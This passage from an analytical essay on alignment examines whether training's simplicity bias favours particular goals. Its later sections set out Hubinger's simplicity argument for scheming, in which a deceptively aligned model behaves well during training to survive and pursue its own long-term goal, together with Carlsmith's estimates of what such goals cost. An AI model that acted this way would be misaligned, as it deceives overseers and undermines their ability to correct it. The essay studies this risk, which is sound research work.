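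As long as the agent keeps going left, the trap and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so their odds never change. With ε = 0.1, the agent remains about 91% sure that turning right is a trap. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, it expects at most about 0.09 from turning right, and it keeps going left as long as it expects more than 0.1 from going left.

The agent never escapes because it never makes the observation that would correct it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can alleviate the problem, for instance by having the agent act on a randomly drawn hypothesis. AIXI's prior is over environments rather than goals, so this is only an analogy. For goals, the equivalent of exploration would be training in situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour.

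### Do all natural machines agree?

Nobody would choose the hydrogen machine except to make a point, so one response is that simplicity is objective and all reasonable machines approximately track it. Carlsmith, who calls this view simplicity realism, has the impression that different measures often agree but does not want to assume that realism is true.

Rathmanner and Hutter defend something close to it in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). They regard machines like H as pathological, because such a machine would have to be absurdly biased towards one string. They suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts, but they admit there is no consensus on which machine that should be. The choice matters because H would fail the test for any limit below 399 bits if everyone accepted U, while both machines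 would pass if everyone accepted H, which can imitate U after a single bit. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called formally identifying natural machines the field's most important open problem and probably its hardest.

Müller tried to solve this problem without first choosing a machine. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. For example, H turns into U after reading one bit, but U turns into H only after reading at least 399 particular bits. One might therefore expect a machine that reads random bits, and keeps turning into whichever universal machine they make it imitate, to spend most of its time as a natural one. But Müller proved that no stable long-run proportions exist for the set of all machines, because the process can continue forever along an endless chain of machines, each very likely to turn into the next.

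Müller also argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave at least the ambiguity that comes from relabelling outputs. Suppose we relabel the outputs of every machine, so that each prints "gold coins" where it used to print "hydrogen" and vice versa. The relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals did, so ease of imitation gives no reason to prefer either set.

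Realism works better when the gap in description length is large. Parity over 20 inputs takes one line of code, while a random lookup table takes about a million bits. The ranking is the same in any two languages whose interpreters for each other total well under a million bits. But the two goals, coins and hydrogen, both have short descriptions, and the gap between them could easily be smaller than an interpreter. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), a theory based on universal priors predicts only what holds for every universal machine. By that standard, such a theory doesn't predict which of the two goals is simpler.

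### Doubts about universal priors

Critics commonly object that universal priors depend on the machine and that no program can compute them. Defenders usually answer the first objection by saying that the priors converge as data arrive, and the second by proposing computable approximations. Neth argues that these answers conflict. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Different approximations can rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies. Two approximations might even move towards complete disagreement given the same evidence.

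Neural networks are computable, so the dilemma applies to them. Even if two networks both approximate a universal prior, they will not necessarily converge on the same predictions, let alone learn the same goal.

Sterkenburg goes further and questions whether it is meaningful to call a learner an approximation of this kind, since any computable prediction method counts as one for some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues had pointed to a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff induction and learning in networks with a simplicity bias. Sterkenburg accepts that their measurements are interesting, but he thinks treating a network's prior as a proxy for "the" universal prior is not very useful or even meaningful. He would rather ask which kinds of data suit this particular bias. His view seems right, since some functions with very short programs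 hardly ever appear in random networks.

People also dispute whether we have any reason to prefer simple hypotheses. Learning theorists have defended Occam's razor with a theorem about learners that choose short programs. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann proves a very similar theorem that, interpreted the same way, would justify preferring complex hypotheses.

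*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* illustrates the point with a learner that numbers all possible rules and, given n examples, considers only those whose number is a prime up to n. With 1,000 examples, it considers 168 rules. A rule that is wrong 1% of the time fits all 1,000 examples with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the chance that any such rule fits is at most about 0.7%. The guarantee would be just as strong if all 168 rules were very long programs.

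Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann omits parts of the definition that rule out an "anti-Occam" version. But they too see Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for learning rather than a failed proof that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. Sterkenburg (2024) takes a middle position and defends a qualified justification.

### Is the network its own reference machine?

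Another response is to use the network itself instead of choosing a language, treating the architecture as the machine and the weights as the program. A function is then simple if it needs few weights, or if random weights often produce it. One advantage, as Carlsmith notes, is that this avoids rewriting the network's algorithm in an arbitrary language.

Most networks are not universal machines. A fixed network that makes one pass through its layers cannot run arbitrary programs, so the invariance theorem gives no constant that bounds the difference between a function's complexity on that network and its complexity in Python. Ebtekar and colleagues see a connection to short programs through small circuits, which narrow networks can encode, but they leave open whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs. Changing the architecture or the distribution of starting weights also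 changes the reference machine. For example, the simplicity ranking of functions can differ between a tanh network with small starting weights and one with large starting weights.

The response may also rely on what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. If we define the complexity of f as −log₂ P(f), the claim that random networks favour simple functions becomes true by definition, and it would hold even for a network that mostly computed random lookup tables.

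This makes the first premise of the inference about goals empty, but not the second. Researchers can still measure P(f) before training and test whether trained networks follow it, as Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues did with handwritten digits. But a short description does not guarantee a high P(f), so to say which goals are simple, researchers would have to estimate how often random weights produce hydrogen-seeking behaviour compared with coin-seeking behaviour.

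The circularity does not arise for measures that do not refer to P(f), such as LZ complexity, the number of weights a function needs, or how quickly a network learns a feature on its own.

### Complexity given what the agent already knows

According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the universal prior, found an objective candidate for the reference machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. Conditional complexity, K(x | y), lets us add that information explicitly as y, which a program can use without adding to its length. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, someone with internet access needs only a download command to get the text of *Hamlet*, while someone with nothing to start from needs the whole text.

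For an agent, y could be its world model. Carlsmith, who credits the point to Hubinger and co-authors, argues that this is the relevant comparison. A capable agent needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its situation, whatever its goal, so using one of them as a goal may add very little complexity.

Suppose that with the world model available, the description lengths on U fall to 18 bits for gold coins, 20 for hydrogen and 25 for following instructions honestly. Gold coins are then only four times as probable as hydrogen, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ times. The interpreter that U needs to imitate H also gets shorter, because it can look up hydrogen in the world model, but it still takes at least 19 bits, which is more than the two-bit gap between gold coins and hydrogen. On H, hydrogen still takes only one bit. So conditioning on the world model brings the goals' description lengths closer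 together, but which goal is simpler can still depend on the reference machine.

Ebtekar and colleagues condition on all the information an observer has, which they call its vantage point. They give a universal machine access to a store of data q, such as a snapshot of the web. If q contains interpreters for all the languages we use, the choice of machine matters much less.

They then prove a result about prediction. Let L be a predictor's total loss on data x, meaning −log₂ of the probability it gave to x. Let M^q be the universal prior with access to q, and let p be the code of any other predictor. Up to a constant that depends only on the machine,

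L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ (bits needed to describe x given q) − (bits needed given both q and p).

The right-hand side is the amount of information about x that p contains and q does not. If p contained 100 bits about next year's football results that were not available from q, it could beat M^q by at most about 100 bits. The paper also proves that no short program can reliably create such information from q.

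This is a good answer to how to choose a machine for prediction, but it does not apply to an agent's goals. The theorem compares predictors on data that eventually arrive, but a goal is not a prediction that later data could prove wrong. Carlsmith notes that, setting aside some forms of moral realism, there are no "true goals" for a simplicity prior to help find. Training may favour simple functions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but that explanation applies less readily to goals.

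The theorem applies to a researcher forecasting which goal an agent will learn, because the agent's later behaviour can show whether the forecast was right. For that researcher, q includes the results of past training experiments. The simplest hypothesis might be that agents pursue whatever was most conspicuous in training, even if the resulting goal takes a long program to describe. Preferring simple hypotheses about training therefore does not imply that training tends to produce simple goals.

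Simplicity could also be measured relative to the network itself. For a pretrained network, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q may include the training data, or the weights that represent them. Adding information to q does not give everything in it a short description. They mention Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to one of its books would be about as long as the book itself, unless that book had a special place in the library. Similarly, even if a world model can represent every goal, some goals may still need long descriptions to pick them out. The length depends on how the particular network stores its concepts.

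## Simple policies and simple goals

Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine and showed that training favours policies with short programs on it, they would still need the fourth premise, that a preference for simple policies is a preference for simple goals. A policy can be far longer or far shorter than the goal it serves. Two inequalities relate their lengths, but neither lets us infer from a short policy a short goal that gives new information about the agent.

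### From goal to policy and back

Let a reward function R represent the goal by giving a number to each action in each state. Let M be a program that simulates the environment, and let the planner be a program that takes R and M and returns a policy with the highest total reward. The planner can be very short if its running time doesn't matter. In a finite environment it can list every policy, simulate each one and keep the first with the highest total. Someone who has all three programs can produce an optimal policy π*, so

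K(π*) ≤ K(R) + K(M) + K(planner) + c,

where c is the few bits needed to join the programs together. If the goal takes 50 bits, the environment 2,000, the planner 500 and the joining 20, some optimal policy takes at most 2,570 bits, even if writing it out as a table would take billions of entries. A simple goal in a simple environment therefore always has a simple optimal policy.

For the other direction, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, build a reward function out of a policy π. It gives 1 for any action that π would take and 0 for every other action:

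R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise.

An agent with this goal can do no better than follow π. A program for R_π needs only a program for π and an instruction to compare two actions, so

K(R_π) ≤ K(π) + c′.

Every simple policy is therefore optimal for some simple goal. But this is the kind of goal Hubinger and colleagues ascribe to a bottle cap, and knowing it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the policy.

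The fourth premise needs a short goal that predicts something, such as "leave by the green door". A short policy does not guarantee such a goal. Suppose a robot values each of a million items according to a coin flip, and it works in a warehouse where pulling a lever always delivers the most valuable item in stock. "Pull the lever" is an optimal policy that takes one line to describe, but the robot's goal takes about a million bits. A robot that only wants to pull levers has the same policy. The two robots would behave differently in a warehouse without a lever, but the length of their shared policy can't be used to tell them apart.

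The first inequality also depends on measuring complexity by program length. It fails for circuit size, because the planner is a short program that may run for a very long time. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a broad class of environments whose rules and rewards need only small constant-depth circuits, while constant-depth circuits for the optimal Q-function must be exponentially large. This function gives the total reward an agent can expect after each action if it acts optimally from then on. The paper's experiments suggest that the gap is common in realistic environments too.

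*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds environments out of 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Small circuits of constant depth can compute the rules of these environments, but computing the optimal policy is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The gap may be even larger when the agent sees only part of the state, since the best action can then depend on everything it has seen so far. If training favours small circuits, it may fail to find the best policy even when the goal is very simple.

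### A target in a ten-by-ten grid

Whether a goal takes fewer bits to store than a policy depends partly on the code needed to turn the goal into actions. Suppose a robot can move up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid. Choosing one of four moves takes 2 bits, so a table with a move for each of the 100 cells takes 200 bits. Naming a target cell takes only 7 bits, since 2⁷ = 128. But the robot also needs a planner and the rules of movement to turn the target into moves. If these take 125 characters of code, at 8 bits each, the total is 1,007 bits, about five times the length of the table.

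The planner is shorter than the tables when the robot has many tasks. If each of m tasks has its own target, the tables take 200m bits and the planner takes 1,000 + 7m, so the planner is shorter once there are six tasks. If each task also has its own arrangement of walls that the robot must remember, the planner needs another 100 bits per task and is shorter only once there are eleven. If the robot can see the walls and the target, the planner doesn't need to store either, and it takes 1,000 bits however many tasks there are.

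If a robot's target is always the top-right corner of an open grid, the robot can go right until it reaches the edge and then go up. Written as "R if x<9 else U", where x is the column number from 0 to 9, this policy takes 15 characters, or 120 bits. If the target can be anywhere in the grid and the robot can see it, a rule for moving to the target's column and then to its row takes 46 characters in the same notation, or 368 bits.

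| Tasks | Tables | Planner | Short rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, target always in the top-right corner | 200 bits | 1,007 bits | 120 bits |
| Open grid, 100 possible targets, all visible | 20,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 368 bits |
| 1,000 visible arrangements of walls, 100 targets in each | 20 million bits | 1,000 bits | no reliable short rule |

Adding targets rules out the tables, but only the walls make planning the shortest option, because they make the best route depend on details that a simple rule ignores.

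In the first row, the shortest policy contains neither a target nor a planner. Every move the robot makes fits both the goal of reaching the top-right corner and the rule "go right whenever possible, otherwise up." If the designers move the target to the bottom-right corner, the robot will still go up. The policy is short because the route is regular, so its length is not evidence that the robot stores a short goal.

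### Splitting a policy into a planner and a goal

Looking for the shortest explanation of the robot's behaviour may not reveal its goal. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that this method cannot pick out the right explanation when it is used to infer what people want from what they do.

People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into behaviour, mistakes included. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. To make the inference as easy as possible, Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer knows the whole policy and the environment. Even then, the behaviour is consistent with every possible reward function, because one possible planner outputs π whatever R is.

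The obvious remedy is to prefer the shortest pair. But three useless pairs are always close to the shortest:

- a planner that follows π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward function R_π;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward function −R_π.

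If a robot always goes left, the first pair describes it as having no preferences and going left by reflex. In the second, it wants to go left. In the third, it wants to avoid going left but always does the opposite of what it wants.

The proof that these pairs are short starts with the shortest pair that explains π. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives π, and a few simple instructions build any of the three useless pairs from π. If the extra instructions take at most c bits, each useless pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. For example, if the shortest pair takes 10,000 bits and c = 100, each useless pair takes at most 10,100 bits.

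The same reasoning shows that simplicity isn't enough to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, produces the policy p would produce for the negative of that function. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel, and the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c. For example, a person who wants money and is good at getting it behaves exactly like a person who wants to be poor and is very bad at it. If the user wants money but an assistant infers the second explanation, it would try to make the user poor.

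The theorem holds only in languages that Mindermann and Armstrong call reasonable, where c is small. They admit that it is false in a language that gives the true pair a one-digit code, as the hydrogen machine does for its favoured answer.

They also conjecture that the true pair is longer than the useless ones. Their main argument is that human mistakes are very detailed. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's goals and mistakes would have to include the size of many such effects. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from errors.

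A good reply to the conjecture is that "run p on R" may be the shortest program for π if human behaviour does come from a planner working on a goal. In that case each useless pair has to contain this program plus a few more instructions, so someone who checked explanations in order of length would find the true pair first. The detail in human mistakes doesn't count against this, since any program for the same behaviour has to reproduce it. Similarly, physicists find useful laws by looking for simple ones, even though a "law" that lists every event in history explains those events without any initial conditions.

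A defender of the conjecture can answer that the true pair specifies which actions are mistakes, which the behaviour alone does not. The true pair must then be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour alone, unless a short calculation can extract that information from the behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether such a calculation exists, so the argument about length is unresolved.

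The reply is weaker against the goal's opposite. Even if the true pair is the shortest, the two minus signs needed to negate it may add only a few bits. With three extra bits and a prior proportional to 2^(−K), the opposite goal is one-eighth as probable as the true one, and observing more behaviour will not change the odds.

The problem is more basic for a trained network, because P(f) is the probability of a policy, not of an explanation for it. The policy "always go left" has one probability however many explanations it has, so a bias towards simple policies can't favour one explanation over another. But researchers can inspect a network's weights, which gives them evidence that Mindermann and Armstrong's observer lacks. If the network represents a goal and plans with it, researchers may be able to find that goal.

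### Search or heuristics

The kind of algorithm that training produces determines whether a network has such a goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that pressure towards short descriptions favours search algorithms. A network can encode a method for finding good actions and an objective for scoring them, instead of encoding the right action for every situation.

In their example, a network has to output a path through one very long maze. Listing every turn takes more and more bits as the maze grows, but a general method for solving mazes stays the same length. Training that strongly favoured short programs could therefore produce a network that solves all mazes, even though it had seen only one. With the 1,000-bit planner from the grid example, this would happen once the path had more than about 1,000 left-or-right turns.

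Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of why varied environments favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can supply P bits in total, and the environment has N situations that each need a completely different policy. To build a network that does x bits of search in each situation, training has to spend f(x) bits. It divides the rest among the N situations, so each situation gets

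(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 situations, the best choice is x = 5, which raises the total per situation only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 situations, x = 50 raises it from 100 to 125. With 1,000 situations, training should devote everything to search, which raises the total from 10 bits to 100.

The model's result depends heavily on its assumption that the situations have nothing in common except that search works in all of them. In the open grid, a 368-bit rule handled 100 targets without search. Hubinger and colleagues themselves mention tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules give perfect play.

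John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, draws a stronger conclusion from the compression argument. He thinks we can probably rule out an agent made of many separate computations, each triggered by different situations, because such a collection is much less compact than a search process with a simple objective. Vendrov quotes this claim and disputes it in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He objects that program length ignores how much computation the program needs. For example, the shortest program for sorting a list probably shuffles it at random until it is in order, which is too slow to use on a long list.

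A neural network has limited computation and memory for each pass through its layers. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any search it does uses computation that it could have used for better heuristics, rules of thumb that give a good action directly. He therefore expects gradient descent to produce something more like a bundle of heuristics. He makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where heuristics do badly and even a weak preference for short programs could be enough to favour search.

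Hubinger and colleagues agree with part of this. They expect a penalty on running time to make search less likely, and they tentatively conjecture that the smallest circuit for a problem never solves it by searching with an objective of its own. But they expect memory to help search, because it lets a network spread a calculation over many steps. Vendrov's objection is therefore strongest for a network that must act after a single pass, and weaker for a language model that writes thousands of words of reasoning first. As with the parity example, the answer depends on whether training keeps program length or computation low.

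Some of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov means evaluating many candidates and returning the best one. He contrasts AlphaZero, a board-game program that considers tens of thousands of positions before a move, with AlphaStar, a StarCraft program that very likely doesn't search this way. Wentworth means any general method that takes an objective and returns a plan for it, as he explains in their exchange under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Such a method can use analogies, break a problem into parts and reuse stored solutions, and it may evaluate very few candidates.

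A bundle of heuristics can count as search in Wentworth's sense if the heuristics work for many different goals. For example, "keep a map of where the walls are" helps a robot reach any target, while "go right at the first junction" helps it reach only some. An agent with enough heuristics of the first kind could pursue a new goal as soon as it had one. How much a network stores in this reusable form matters more for predicting its goals than how many candidates it compares.

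A compact agent also doesn't have to contain one fixed objective. The compression argument favours a general planning method over a list of plans, and it applies in the same way to objectives. A network could contain a short rule that generates an objective from the current situation, such as winning the current game or finishing the current errand. Its behaviour would involve search, but the objective would vary with the situation.

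### What a goal slot costs

Many arguments about which goals training favours assume a goal slot, a separate part of the agent that holds its goal and that one could change while its planning and knowledge stayed the same. As Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, points out, Hubinger's 2022 analysis approximates the complexity of an agent as

complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimisation procedure + complexity of the goal,

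and assumes that only the last term differs between the agents it compares.

The sum resembles the right-hand side of the first inequality, which gives only an upper limit on the length of a policy. In the open grid with a fixed target, the sum is 1,007 bits, while the shortest policy is 120 bits. Comparing two agents by the lengths of their goals makes sense only if both have this structure and the rest of each agent is the same. Carlsmith doubts the second condition as well, because agents with different goals may need different kinds of reasoning, which could take extra weights.

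Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that fully separating an agent's goal, planner and world model is inefficient. If the agent must be able to pursue any goal, its world model has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal. It also has to plan from scratch instead of storing the results of planning for situations that recur. Much of reinforcement learning avoids these inefficiencies by training a policy that maps observations directly to actions. This takes far less computation to run, but a policy trained for one reward function may be very bad for another.

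Millidge sees this as a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, with full separation at one extreme. He thinks that people and powerful neural networks lie somewhere in between. This seems right, and the grid example shows why the answer depends on the agent. A goal slot wastes nearly 900 bits in a robot with one fixed target, but a robot with thousands of mazes to solve needs something similar.

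When the tasks have visible targets, though, the target is in the robot's input, not its weights. The robot's learned goal is then "reach whichever cell is marked". Training on varied tasks gives a reason to expect a general planner, but it doesn't imply that the planner will have a fixed goal of its own, or that such a goal would be simple.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope go further than Millidge, whose essay they quote under the heading "Goal slots are expensive". As evidence, they say that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. This is weak evidence about what happens inside the network, because training could still produce a separation on its own even though engineers do badly when they impose one.

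They call the view that goals explain an agent's behaviour "goal realism". They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that talk of goals just describes patterns in behaviour. On this view, an agent learns many heuristics that are active in particular contexts, and people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. For small N, the result depends mostly on which plans the language model tends to propose. For very large N, they expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating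 theatre forever and never operate. They don't expect the system to invent clever schemes to prevent lawsuits in either case.

One could answer that this system does pursue its objective, a low score from the classifier, and that only the label "avoid lawsuits" is wrong. But the example still shows that a short label may leave out most of an objective's content. The classifier's complexity includes all its errors, and at large N those errors determine the behaviour.

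If goals are only descriptions of policies, as the reductionist view holds, then we can predict behaviour by knowing which policies training favours, without the fourth premise's inference from policies to goals. But the problem of proxies remains. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, when the two coincide in its natural habitat. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That answer is enough for a frog that stays in its pond, but a frog in a laboratory full of black pellets will either snap at the pellets or ignore them, and we still need to predict which, whether we describe it as the frog's goal or as its policy.

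### Why would a simple policy be better?

Occam's razor is usually a rule about beliefs. We have reason to favour beliefs with short descriptions because probabilities must add up to 1. Only two hypotheses can have one-bit codes, only four can have two-bit codes, and so on, so it makes sense to save the short codes for the hypotheses most likely to be true.

Nothing similar limits the value of actions. Discovering that one plan is better than expected doesn't make the other plans worse. A policy written as an enormous table gets the same reward as a one-line rule that chooses the same actions. So even someone confident that simple theories tend to be true may wonder why simple policies should tend to be good.

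One answer is that simple policies follow from simple beliefs. Suppose an agent picks a hypothesis M at random according to its current beliefs about the environment, including the rewards, and follows the best policy for M. By the first inequality, the policy's shortest description is at most a constant longer than M's, because the instruction "find the best policy" has a fixed length. An agent whose beliefs favour simple hypotheses will therefore tend to follow simple policies. If finding the best policy takes too long, the agent can use an approximate method h instead, and the limit on the description's length becomes K(M) + K(h).

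This explains why a sensible agent might have simple policies, but not why anyone should prefer a policy because it is simple. The simplicity is in the agent's theory of its environment, which here includes the rewards, so a guess about the rewards can be right or wrong. A network that maps observations to actions may not contain such a theory, and if it doesn't, the argument gives no reason to expect its policy to be simple.

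Another answer is that an agent can only estimate how good a policy is from a limited number of trials, so the policy with the best estimate may just have been lucky. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 independent trials of every policy, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If it chooses among the 1,024 policies with ten-bit descriptions, there is at least a 95% chance that no estimate is more than 0.07 too high. If it chooses among all the policies with 1,000-bit descriptions, that bound rises to 0.59, which is almost useless.

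But the protection comes from the small number of candidates, as it did for the learner that considered only prime-numbered rules. Any set of 1,024 long policies chosen in advance would give the same protection.

Simplicity has a more practical benefit when an agent faces many related tasks. *Minimum Description Length Control* describes a method in which an agent learns what its tasks have in common and condenses this into a simpler representation. Agents using this method learned faster and did better on new tasks, both in small discrete problems and in continuous control. Simplicity helps here because the tasks share a structure. The 368-bit rule was useful in the grid for the same reason, and it would stop being useful if someone added walls.

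Common training methods do not consistently favor simple policies either. Several leading reinforcement-learning algorithms, such as PPO and SAC, give the agent a bonus for varying its actions. Weight penalties are more common in networks that predict something, such as future reward. So a simplicity bias in a policy network may be a side effect of tools that researchers developed for prediction.

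Even the argument from simple beliefs doesn't apply to goals because, as Carlsmith points out, moral realism aside, there are no true goals for a simplicity prior to track. He compares training that favoured simple goals to a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simpler morality, because simpler theories tend to be right about other things. A person could have this habit, and a network could have a similar one, since training can produce biases that have no justification.

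## The argument that simplicity favours misaligned goals

The fifth premise of the inference is that the simplest goals that fit training are not the intended ones. The best-known argument for this premise is about scheming and comes from Hubinger's 2022 talk.

### Three models with the same training record

Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough to weed out crude proxies. An agent that runs to the right-hand edge of the screen because the coin is always there will fail once the designers move the coin. If they keep adding cases like this, he argues, only a model that fully understands what they want will get a perfect score. He considers three kinds of model that would:

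- An internally aligned model has the intended goal written into it.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its designers want and doing that. It contains an instruction that picks out their wishes, such as "whatever the head of the company says", and no description of the wishes themselves.
- A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has some other long-term goal. It does what the designers want during training so that it will still be around to pursue its own goal afterwards.

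The three behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on its inductive bias. Hubinger describes two pictures of that bias. In one, the result depends on the route that training happens to take. For example, copies of the language model BERT that had the same extra training sometimes generalised very differently. In the other, every route leads to much the same simple solution, as when a small network memorises arithmetic problems for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. Hubinger leans slightly towards the second picture, partly because of the work by Mingard and colleagues comparing trained networks with random ones. The simplicity argument assumes this picture, and runs as follows:

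1. A model's complexity is roughly the sum given in the previous section, of its world model, its optimisation procedure and its objective.
2. The world model and the optimisation procedure are essentially the same in all three kinds of model, because all of them have to understand the world and plan well.
3. An aligned objective costs more as the intended goal becomes more complex. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole goal. A corrigibly aligned model only needs the simplest instruction that always picks the goal out, but that also gets longer.
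4. A schemer's objective can be the simplest long-term goal there is, because any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. Its cost stays the same however complex the intended goal is.

If the intended goal is complex enough, the schemer is therefore the simplest of the three. This table illustrates the argument with invented lengths for the objective.

| Intended goal | Internally aligned | Corrigibly aligned | Schemer |
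|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 40 bits | 40 bits | 60 bits |
| Fairly complex | 500 bits | 150 bits | 60 bits |
| Very complex | 10,000 bits | 400 bits | 60 bits |

In the first row, the argument favours the aligned models. Carlsmith points out that designers may be training for something as simple as collecting gold coins within an episode. He also notes that Hubinger and co-authors have elsewhere described minimising next-word prediction error as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is one reason Hubinger thinks scheming is unlikely to arise when a language model only learns to predict text. He is more worried about later training towards something complex, such as human approval.

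Hubinger doubts that real models divide neatly into three parts, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that agents have a separate goal slot. But he thinks his conclusions from this picture will generalise. He measures how strongly training favours a schemer over an aligned model in bits, and calls this the number of bits by which we are "underwater". If it is 10 bits, a modest change such as combining several models might be enough to overcome it. If it is 10,000 bits, developers may have to fundamentally change how they train models. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

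### Does scheming take extra machinery?

The argument assumes that a schemer's world model and planner are no more complex than an aligned model's. When Hubinger gave the talk, a listener objected that a schemer also has to model the training process and work out how to get through it. Hubinger answered that this takes more computation but no more weights. All three models already understand the training process and have a general planner. If the planner's goal is to have as many gold coins as possible in the long run, it can work out each time it runs that behaving well now will lead to more coins later, so the weights don't have to store that conclusion.

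Hubinger accepts that the extra reasoning makes a schemer slower, so a training process that favoured fast models would disfavour schemers. He sees only a little hope in this, because he argues from double descent that developers will move away from fast models.

Belrose and Pope think the extra reasoning is a bigger obstacle. They describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower networks, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. Their objection concerns how much computation a network can do in sequence, not how long its program is, so it is weaker for a model that can write out its reasoning. Hubinger suggests that a preference for short written reasoning might lead a model to answer easy questions honestly and scheme only on hard ones.

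Carlsmith's doubt about extra weights applies here too, since a schemer has to reason about the value of getting reward and about when to stop behaving well. The doubt seems plausible if a network's planning consists of many specialised skills. For example, a model whose training tasks all end within an hour may never develop the ability to plan years ahead, and would need extra machinery for a long-term goal to affect its behaviour. How much this matters depends on how many bits a schemer saves by having a simpler goal.

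### What a pointer costs

Carlsmith first estimates the most that a schemer could save by not representing a complex concept at all. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty. If it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a million parameters on average. A schemer with a one-parameter goal would therefore save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model's capacity.

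But the schemer doesn't save even that much, because its world model has to contain those concepts anyway. As with conditional complexity, the relevant measure is the extra information needed to use a concept as a goal. Carlsmith follows Hubinger in describing the goal as a pointer to a concept stored elsewhere.

A pointer to a complex concept may not need to be longer than a pointer to a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Suppose pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and *wabi-sabi* takes 10,000, and the model stores its concepts in order of complexity, with pleasure in position 15 and *wabi-sabi* in position 125,355. A pointer that gives the position in binary takes 4 bits for pleasure and 17 bits for *wabi-sabi*. The concepts differ by 9,977 parameters, but their pointers differ by only 13 bits, and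 even that difference depends on the order in which the model stores the concepts.

A schemer could still have an advantage, because many different goals would motivate scheming. In another of Carlsmith's examples, the intended goal is at position 12,634 in a database of concepts and reward is at position 35,364, so pointing to them takes 14 and 16 bits. If any of the first 100 positions contains a goal that would motivate scheming, pointing to it takes at most 7 bits. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best version of the simplicity argument, as long as the database isn't taken too literally.

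Hubinger thinks a pointer to the intended goal would be long because it would have to exclude similar goals. He compares a corrigibly aligned model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but might be a person. Similarly, "what this person says", "what the person in that chair says" and "what the head of the company says" usually agree, but a model that has picked the wrong one will eventually make mistakes.

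However, if the world model already contains a thousand candidates like these, choosing the right one takes only about ten bits. Hubinger's assumption that every successful model fully understands what the designers want also makes it more likely that the right candidate is there. He could reply that a model might work out the designers' wishes case by case without storing them as a single concept, leaving nothing to point to. The pointer argument fails only if a real network does this, and nobody knows whether one does.

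### Are fifty bits a lot?

Carlsmith also gives a rough upper limit on the advantage. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, about a quadrillion. It could label each one with a different 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per pointer on average. If the pointer to the simplest suitable non-scheming goal is about average in length, a schemer saves at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

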